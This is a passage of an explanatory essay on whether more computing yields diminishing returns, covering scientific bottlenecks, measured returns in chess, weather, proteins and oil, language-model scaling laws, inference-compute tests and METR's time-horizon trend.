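Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. If an error in measuring the starting point doubles every day, measuring that point 1,000 times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days. A faster computer with the same measurements may not extend it at all. Amodei's remaining limits are physical laws, such as the speed of light, and human constraints, such as clinical trial rules and unwillingness to change habits. These can take longer than any calculation. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical researcher waits 12 to 18 months for a grant.

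The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chance alone makes many questions impossible to answer. In a passage that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, because the remaining error is unavoidable. They think chess is different because people play it far below the possible standard.

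The journalist Timothy B. Lee also warned against generalizing from chess, in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). A company can switch its computers from one task to another, but it can't do the same with knowledge. Knowing a lot about French literature does not help a person or a machine design a rocket. Lee imagined a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks and would learn very little from another 180. To get further, people have to try things out, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament.

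Lee expected AI to level off near human ability on many tasks once it had learned what people know. The proofs of autumn 2026 show that it has since gone well beyond that in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof without an experiment, so mathematics is more like chess than like the search for a filament. The proofs are evidence against any claim that AI can't get past what people already know, but they don't weaken Lee's point about experiments.

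### Whether people use the results

A finding can also go unused until somebody reads and trusts it. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the number of scientific papers has multiplied without a matching increase in progress. If so, AI that helps scientists write papers faster could leave the real obstacle in place, or make it worse by giving everyone more to read. Rescher's figures for publications and fundamental discoveries fit this argument, but they would fit equally well if important discoveries were getting harder to make.

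EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the same reasoning to the economy. Countries have added a great many researchers without getting more growth, though most growth models imply that they should have. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1870, while electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Charles Jones suggests this may be because no single technology can change the long-run rate, or because growth would have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions.

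In a 2005 post, Quiggin argued that if people keep using computers for the same things, computing becomes nearly free and stops mattering to growth. Cheap computing can raise the growth rate, he wrote, only if computers take over more and more of what people do, so that those activities begin to improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications around 1990, when digital networks took over and productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent.

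Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases of computing rise when its price falls by 1 percent. Suppose the price falls 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of 1.1, people buy about 2,000 times as much computing and spend twice as much. With an elasticity of 0.9, they buy about 500 times as much and spend half as much. Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He guessed the true value was slightly above 1.

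He also suggested, without working it out, that the elasticity might stay near 1 if most problems eventually became like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that an amount of computing C is worth v ln C to its buyer, and each unit costs P. The buyer adds computing until the next unit is worth only its price, which happens when v/C = P. Total spending, PC, then equals v whatever the price, so cheaper computing leads people to buy more of it without spending more.

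The record since then is close to the knife-edge. In Charles Jones's slides, information technology stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent of US output from 1985 to 2025, while the price of computing fell enormously. He takes this as a sign of weak links. But it is hard to tell from one ratio whether computing had little more to offer or people were slow to find uses for it.

Economists had a similar argument in the 1980s. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, more than a decade after businesses had begun buying computers in large numbers. They were uneven, and according to Blekhman, companies had to reorganize to get them. He expects science to take at least as long to benefit from AI, because universities and funding agencies change slowly. Solow's paradox is therefore much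 better evidence of a delay than of a permanent limit.

### How computing could shrink the slow steps

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but faster computers might shrink that part too. If they let the team with four months of laboratory work find its answer with a tenth as many experiments, that work would take 12 days, and the whole project would run about 25 times faster than at the start, instead of 2.5 times.

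Part of the saving could come from choosing experiments better. If a program could rank Edison's 1,600 materials well enough to place a good one among the first 16, he would need at most a hundredth as many tests. Bostrom told Lee in an interview that a designer who is unsure how a molecule will behave can measure it carefully, but a smarter designer might choose a different structure that works whatever the measurement would show. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

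Simulation can also save more time than Kelly allowed. He was right that researchers must test a simulation at the pace of the thing it imitates, but they can then reuse it thousands of times under conditions close to those they tested. A new drug with an unfamiliar effect may well fall outside those conditions.

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new ways to measure things, not just as a tool that analyzes data. He estimates that over half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as genome sequencing. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few people have made a large share of them, often on small budgets, and many of the discoveries do not depend on one another.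 He expects intelligence to get around most of the limits on his list over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

More robots help most with experiments that can run side by side. If a project needs ten rounds of one month each, and every round depends on the last, a thousand robots still need ten months. They can try more possibilities in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds. Trials that measure whether patients survive for five years are harder to shorten. Researchers could measure an early sign instead, such as a substance in the blood, but only after somebody has followed patients long enough to show that the sign predicts survival.

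Smith adds that AI could collect knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that few, if any, competitors can match, because hundreds of small tricks are spread among its employees. Smith argues that AI with cameras and sensors throughout a factory could pick up such tricks and quickly test improvements. This would relieve the shortage of private, practical knowledge that Lee described, though companies would have to agree to the recording.

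Benjamin Jones's model indicates how much of the slow work AI would have to take over. Suppose again that machines account for a third of spending, and that AI becomes infinitely good at all the existing machine tasks and any others it takes over. If it takes over a quarter of the tasks human researchers do now, progress becomes four times as fast. If it takes over half, progress becomes nine times as fast, and at 90 percent, 225 times. Beyond a certain point, taking over another task speeds up progress far more than doing the old ones better. In pure mathematics or software, AI might take over nearly everything, while in particle physics or drug development much of the work is experimental.

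Jones and Tonetti also tried to estimate how quickly this could happen across the economy. In their model, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises only to about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people improve at them.

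The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously they take weak links. Charles Jones cites the self-driving car as a precedent for slow automation. Driverless cars finished a desert race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA in 2005, but Smith notes that two decades later long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did ten years ago.

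## Measured returns to computing in games, weather, proteins, oil and AI

In a few fields, people have recorded both their computing power and their results for decades, so researchers can measure the returns instead of assuming them. The main historical study is the one by Thompson and colleagues, who fitted the formula for logarithmic returns, R = a + b log₁₀C, to five fields. The gain per tenfold rise is b:

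| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold rise | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory oil wells | 33 | 43 percentage points more successes | 85% |

The chess data run from 1957, when Alex Bernstein wrote a program for an IBM mainframe, to the 2019 world computer championship. Over that period, the number of positions programs examined per second grew about 100 million times. A gain of 242 rating points means that the improved program would score about 80 percent against its earlier version. When planning Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, its designers had expected nearly the same return, about 200 points per tenfold rise in speed.

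The Go data start in 1990 because few programmers before then recorded how much computing they used. The formula fits Go worst, and computing power accounts for only about half of the differences between programs. One likely reason is that Go programs improved abruptly after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising moves by sampling.

For weather, Thompson and colleagues examined the US weather agency's supercomputers, whose power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in temperature forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For forecasts made four to seven days ahead, the error fell by 0.30 to 0.36 degrees with each tenfold rise in computing power, and this relationship accounted for 73 to 92 percent of the variation in error.

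The protein and oil results rest on much less data. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from a long-running contest in predicting protein structures and could work out the computing power for only five entries, two of them versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. They had planned to study four oil companies but were left with only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next.

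### How much of the gain comes from computing

The share of variation explained measures how closely results followed computing power, not what would have happened if computing power had stayed the same. Computing power rose steadily in all five fields, and so did much else. If better algorithms or new weather satellites also arrived at a steady pace, the figure for computing includes their effect.

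BP is the clearest case of how hard it is to separate the effect of computing from other trends. Companies drill the easy sites first, so Thompson and colleagues allowed for a yearly trend. They estimated that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year with constant computing power, and that each tenfold increase in computing power raised it by 43 points. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which implies a gain of about 230 points from computing and a loss of about 290 from the trend. Neither change is possible by itself, because a success rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent. Computing power rose almost steadily from year to year, so neither estimate is reliable without the other.

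In an appendix, Thompson and colleagues used a stricter test, checking whether results improved most when computing power rose most. The estimated gain per tenfold rise in computing power fell to 93 points in chess, 22 percentage points at BP and 0.21 degrees in three-day forecasts, but was still 209 points in Go. The estimates for chess and for forecasts four to seven days ahead were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. This test can miss some of the benefit of faster computing, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

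The best evidence that computing causes the improvement comes from experiments. Before the weather agency buys a faster computer, its staff run a forecast on the existing one for longer than daily use allows, and check whether the forecast improves. Thompson also told Zewe that forecasts improved sharply when the agency installed a new machine. This is convincing evidence that computing helps, though not that it produced the whole improvement of a third of a degree.

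The Rosetta@home project at the University of Washington, which borrows time on tens of thousands of computers, isolated the effect of computing by calculating more candidate structures for each protein with the same method. A tenfold rise in computing added only 0.3 points for the hardest proteins, the kind in the main analysis, and 0.6 to 0.8 for easier ones. (The study's text gives gains ten times larger, but the rest of its table fits only the smaller figures.) On these figures, more computing with an unchanged method accounts for about a twentieth of the 6.7 points. The rest came with new methods, although some of those, including AlphaFold, needed the extra computing and a large stock of measured structures to learn from.

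In chess, too, better programs seem to account for some of the gains, since Hippke estimated that a modern program would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop. The figures in the table are therefore a fair guide to what a field gains over decades from more computing and better programs together. Running an unchanged program on a faster computer is likely to bring a smaller gain.

### Why chess and weather need so much more computing

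A chess program that considers m moves at each turn and can examine C positions looks log C / log m turns ahead, so its depth grows with the logarithm of its speed. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, its rating also grows with the logarithm of speed. People have observed this steady gain per turn, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

The formula also doesn't explain why chess and Go gained almost the same number of points. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 different positions and a Go game in about 130,000. If programs examined every move, a tenfold rise in speed would let them look about 0.8 of a turn further ahead in chess and 0.4 in Go. Good programs ignore most moves and use part of any extra computing to judge each position more carefully. But the number of legal moves affects how much computing a program needs to reach a given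 standard. Thompson and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 as Deep Blue used against Kasparov.

In weather forecasting, the difficulty is that small errors grow. If the error in the starting measurements is e₀ and errors double every T days, the error after t days is

e = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

If a forecast's error starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, the forecast is useful for T log₂(limit/e₀) days, where "limit" is the largest acceptable error. Each tenfold cut in the starting error therefore adds about 3.3T days, however accurate the measurements already were.

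Faster computers can calculate the weather on a finer grid, but they can't measure the atmosphere. Suppose the grid adds an error proportional to the width of its blocks. Doubling the resolution takes eight times the computation, so a tenfold rise in computing power makes the blocks 2.15 times narrower. If errors double every day, this adds 1.1 days to the forecast. The resolution grows as a power of computing power, but because errors grow exponentially, the length of the forecast grows only logarithmically.

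The historical gain was a little smaller. Each tenfold rise in computing power let forecasts reach roughly 0.7 of a day further ahead with the same accuracy. In the regressions, a five-day forecast had an error 0.94 degrees larger than a three-day forecast from the same computer. The error fell by a third of a degree per tenfold rise, so five-day forecasts needed about 700 times as much computing power to become as good as three-day forecasts had been. The weather agency's computing power grew by about half each year, so this took about 16 years.

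The growth of errors is only part of the explanation. The error three days ahead fell by about 8 percent with each tenfold rise in computing power. It would have more than halved if blocks 2.15 times smaller had cut every error by the same factor. Much of the error must therefore come from sources that a finer grid can't remove, such as gaps in the observations. Forecasters also use a great deal of computing to run the same forecast 50 to 100 times from slightly different starting points. They do this to estimate how uncertain the forecast is, but it doesn't improve the measurements.

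Many meteorologists want a grid with blocks 1 kilometer wide. According to Thompson and colleagues, this and other refinements would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. Growth at the old pace would provide that much computing power in about 19 more years, and if the historical relationship held, the error in three-day forecasts would fall by another 1.1 degrees. Their data end before forecasters began to use programs that learn from past weather, which need far less computing for each forecast.

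### Training larger AI models

Developers of language models can measure returns more precisely, because they can train a whole series of models that differ only in size and in the amount of data. They usually measure the loss, L, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text. The loss falls with training compute, C, approximately as

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

No model's loss can fall below E, because nobody can predict text perfectly. K is a constant, and κ determines how quickly the rest of the loss, the reducible error, shrinks.

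Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out where κ comes from. A larger model reduces one part of the error as N^(−α), where N is the number of adjustable values in the model. More training text reduces another part as D^(−β), where D is the amount of text. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget must trade one against the other. The best division of the budget gives

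κ = αβ/(α + β)

Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute, which is about a million times (2²⁰) if κ = 0.05 and about a hundred times if κ = 0.15. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the computing power of AI chips sold, the halving would take about 15 years in the first case and 5 in the second.

Language models have produced both values, largely because researchers treat the floor differently. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI left the floor, E, out of their influential 2020 law and found an exponent of about 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included it in 2022, and their exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give κ = 0.154. Leaving out the floor makes a curve that levels off above zero look like a very slow decline toward zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a test on six models of different sizes in which omitting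 the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and made the fit much worse.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists constants for the DeepMind formula that put the floor on loss at 1.69. By that formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would have a loss of 1.91, which would fall to 1.85 with ten times the compute and to 1.80 with a hundred times. The hundredfold increase would halve the reducible error, the part above the floor, from 0.22 to 0.11, but would cut the total loss by only 6 percent. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.91 is below the floor.

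Because the curve is so flat, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated passages in the training data raised the loss by 2 to 4 percent, as much as losing 19 to 33 percent of the compute would have. Better methods can have the same effect as adding compute. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, changed how a model's weights are updated during training and improved compute efficiency by up to 40 percent. By the DeepMind formula, a 40 percent rise in compute lowers the reducible error by about 5 percent.

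The exponents vary much more between scientific fields. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports α = 0.225 and β = 0.059 for models of the sprays of particles produced by collisions. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports α = 0.81 and β = 0.57 for models trained on a collection of about 200 million cells.

| Type of model | κ | Compute needed to halve the reducible error |
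|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 0.047 | 2.7 million times |
| Language, no floor | 0.05 | 1 million times |
| Language, with a floor | 0.154 | 90 times |
| Single cells | 0.33 | 8 times |

The particle-physics models were small, and the data did not determine their floor, so the first figure could change a great deal. The small β also suggests that more data of the same kind helped these models very little. Even so, a single exponent for "AI" would be misleading, because eight times the compute could give a research group that models cells an improvement that another group might not get from a million times the compute.

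A lower loss is useful only if the model can do more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates training compute to the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained large and small versions in almost the same way. Over about four tenfold increases in compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which is a power law. Because methods barely changed within each family, this result comes closer than the chess or weather data to isolating the effect of compute.

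### Computing used while a model works

A trained model can also use more computing when it works on a task. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and a model with a larger token budget can try more approaches and check its work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including this one, although more training compute still helps.

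The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, measured the returns to computing in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The institute gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five sets of test problems. Each model made ten attempts at each problem and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. When the text of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary and continued.

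The researchers then compared scores at the token budgets that testers usually allow with scores at much larger ones. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold steps in the budget makes the tests easier to compare:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
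| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small because the budget was only 37 percent larger than usual. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was almost as large as in mathematics, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

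These gains may be larger than an ordinary user would get. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 without it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model that gives medical advice has no such check, which may be why the HealthBench scores hardly changed.

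AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a collection of shorter hacking tasks, there were about 8 percent that models solved only when they had 10 million tokens or more. AISI used to stop its tests at 2.5 million tokens, and at that limit it would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

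The token budget also changes the measured time horizon, for which AISI used a strict version: the length of task that a model completes in 80 percent of attempts. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold with twenty times the tokens, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.65. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, an exponent of 0.6.

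AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens any model had needed, across 289 software and hacking tasks, and found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. In its rounded examples, a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour's task needs millions and a week's work needs billions. Tokens rise faster than working time in these examples, so they show diminishing returns, as the time horizons do. Individual tasks varied widely around the trend.

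Some of the return to extra tokens requires no skill, because it comes from making more attempts. Suppose two identical programs make n and m separate attempts at a problem, and each keeps its best. The best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the odds that the first program has it are n to m. Odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale, so a program that makes ten times as many attempts gains exactly 400 points, whatever the problem.

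Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, proved this and judged four AI agents against it. Agents are models that use tools and work through many steps. These worked on fourteen problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly, using up to 100 million tokens per session. At first, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold rise in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four gained less in the combined results, so starting afresh would have used the tokens better than continuing. On one packing problem, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

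Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and keeps refining it, even if another would be better. By contrast, in seven contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, the best human programmers gained more from each doubling of their working time than from the one before, presumably because they kept learning about the problem. Diminishing returns at this stage are therefore partly due to a weakness of current agents. A better way of managing long tasks could change the shape of the curve as well as raise it.

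### Telling a logarithm from a power law

Thompson and colleagues described their results as logarithmic, but they also fitted power laws to the same data. The exponents were very small, from about 0.02 for seven-day weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil. The power laws fitted about as well as the logarithmic curves. In chess, the power law accounted for 80 percent of the variation and the logarithmic curve for 88 percent. In Go, the figures were 63 and 49 percent. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because those for the power law refer to variation in the logarithm of the result.

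Because the exponent is so small, the logarithmic and power-law curves are almost the same over any range that people have observed. For a chess program that examines 100 million positions per second, the logarithmic formula predicts a rating of about 3,010 and the power law about 2,950. This gap is smaller than the 180 points by which actual programs typically differ from the logarithmic formula. The predictions separate clearly only far beyond the data, such as at 10¹⁶ positions per second, where the logarithmic formula would give about 4,950 and the power law about 7,400.

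The choice of formula matters sooner for weather. If every tenfold rise in computing power removed another third of a degree of error, three-day forecasts would be perfect after nine more rises, which is impossible. If each rise instead removed 8 percent of the remaining error, as in a power law, about 1.4 degrees would be left after nine. The power law is more believable over the long run, although it would also fail if errors in the observations put a lower limit on forecast error.

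Test scores for AI models raise a different problem, because they can't exceed 100 percent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper on which Thompson also worked, considered a question that a model answers correctly only if it gets every token right. If the reducible error per token is L and the answer has n tokens, the chance of success is about e^(−Ln). Suppose that it starts at 5 percent and that each tenfold rise in compute cuts L by 30 percent, as in the DeepMind formula. The successive scores are then

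5, 12, 23, 35, 48, 60, 70, 78 and 84 percent.

Between 12 and 70 percent, each step adds 10 to 13 points, so the growth looks logarithmic. But the underlying error follows a power law throughout, and the full curve is S-shaped. A straight line can fit a short stretch of such a curve extremely well. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026), the logarithm of compute accounted for 95.5 to 99.7 percent of the variation in three models' accuracy, but their answer limit ranged only from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

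The data therefore can't distinguish logarithmic returns from a power law with a small exponent in chess, Go, protein prediction and oil exploration. The case for logarithmic returns is strongest where they follow from the procedure, as with the depth of a full chess search, the extra days of forecast from better measurements and the 400 points from repeated attempts.

Power laws have better support in AI training. In the DeepMind formula, three tenfold increases in computing from 10²⁴ operations lower the loss by 0.066, 0.046 and 0.032. Under a logarithm, the three drops would be equal. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, advises reading the word "law" with care. Ferbach and colleagues needed two power-law terms and a floor to fit their own models, so the simple formula is an approximation.

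AISI's time horizons also fit a power law better than a logarithmic curve. The time horizon was 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. A logarithmic curve through those two points would give an impossible minus 7 hours at 250,000 tokens, while a power law gives 27 minutes.

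## Whether diminishing returns depend on the unit of measurement

With each tenfold rise in computing power, chess programs gained about the same number of rating points, while the time horizons of AI models grew by about the same multiple. The first pattern looks logarithmic and the second follows a power law, partly because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale.

### Chess ratings as a logarithmic scale

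If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player's average score per game will be

score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Dividing this by the opponent's expected score gives the odds, which equal 10^(D/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1.

Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 242 rating points per tenfold rise in computing power. This gain multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about 4, so the odds grow as computing power to the power 0.6. Doubling computing power therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but returns diminish much less in odds than in rating points, which grow logarithmically. Over the hundred-million-fold rise in computing power in the data, the rating rises by eight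 equal steps, while the odds rise about 70,000-fold. With the stricter estimate of 93 points, the exponent would be only 0.23.

In another unit, the same gains look like increasing returns. Suppose that a program starts level with its opponent, that the two play a match of five games, and that no game is drawn:

| Rise in computing power | Rating lead | Expected score | Odds of winning a game | Odds of winning the match |
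|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10-fold | 242 | 80% | 4 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 100-fold | 484 | 94% | 16 to 1 | 560 to 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 726 | 98.5% | 65 to 1 | 30,000 to 1 |
| 10,000-fold | 968 | 99.6% | 263 to 1 | 1.9 million to 1 |

All the columns describe the same five contests, but the expected score levels off, the rating rises in a straight line, and the odds of winning the match grow faster than computing power. A strong favorite has to lose three games to lose the match, so the match odds grow roughly as the cube of the odds for one game.

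### Small errors and long tasks

A similar conversion applies to tasks with many steps. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the length that the model completes half the time is

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

H is about 69 steps when p is 99 percent, 693 steps at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the task length H by about ten. The first tenfold gain takes 0.9 percentage points of extra accuracy, and the second takes only 0.09.

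Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short questions can make AI progress look slower than it is. They then tested how long models could keep going on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

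The researchers tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest model in each family got the first sum right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, though the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

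The models' accuracy must have fallen during the task, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. At a constant 99 percent, a model would have lasted 69 turns, but failing by turn 15 implies an average of about 95 percent. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that each model could see. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Very large models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

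The last experiment measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. No model that answered without first writing out its reasoning managed more than six words. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540. Their accuracies per step differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's list is 18 times longer.

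Adding up numbers is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Their score also gives no credit to a model that notices a mistake and corrects it.

### Time horizons that double every few months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regularly measures the time horizons of new ones. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on every task, fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate as tasks get longer, and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent as the model's time horizon. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

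METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at about 131 days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks. The time horizon would grow about 3.3-fold a year at the seven-month rate and about tenfold at the 3.6-month rate.

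By the formula above, the horizon doubles whenever the error rate per step halves. Three halvings take a model from 99 percent accuracy per step to 99.5, 99.75 and then 99.875 percent. Someone who tested only single steps would record gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points and might conclude that progress was slowing, although the horizon had doubled each time.

The error falls slowly only when measured in percentage points. In relative terms, it would have to fall about tenfold a year to keep up with the November trend. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible error in DeepMind's scaling law, a tenfold cut would take about three million times as much training compute, so something else must account for most of the trend. The original METR study credited mainly greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A model that corrects 90 percent of its errors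 has a horizon ten times longer than one that makes errors equally often and corrects none.

Models also fail for reasons other than slips at individual steps. If every step carried the same risk, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete almost any two-hour task about half the time. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Longer horizons therefore come partly from models learning to do kinds of task they could not do before.

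The same proportional increase in human working time also adds more difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Progress could be quick in one range and slow in another even if the doubling time is steady.

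Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people seems to be a smaller problem for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change how fast they double.

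### Hard problems and small advantages

The question of units also arises in arguments from computational complexity. Naam, the software engineer Vinding quoted on Intel, argued that designing intelligence is probably a problem in which the work required grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows as the square of the intelligence being designed, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself.

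Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, which would produce a successor exactly as intelligent with almost no work. He also pointed out that Naam's relationship, in which each unit of computing adds less intelligence, can be restated as each doubling of intelligence taking more computing. Growth then continues for as long as computing does.

Gwern broke the wider argument into a series of claims and thought each one was weak. The claims are that most important tasks are computationally hard, that even the best machine can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, and that these rewards never add up to much.

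Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people can often accept approximate answers or methods that don't work in every case. The best-known hard problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest. People can also change the problem to make it easier, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that steers badly to follow.

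The formulas for running time also leave out constant factors, and Gwern noted that careful programming and specialized chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. Like faster hardware, these speedups help much less when a method's running time grows exponentially.

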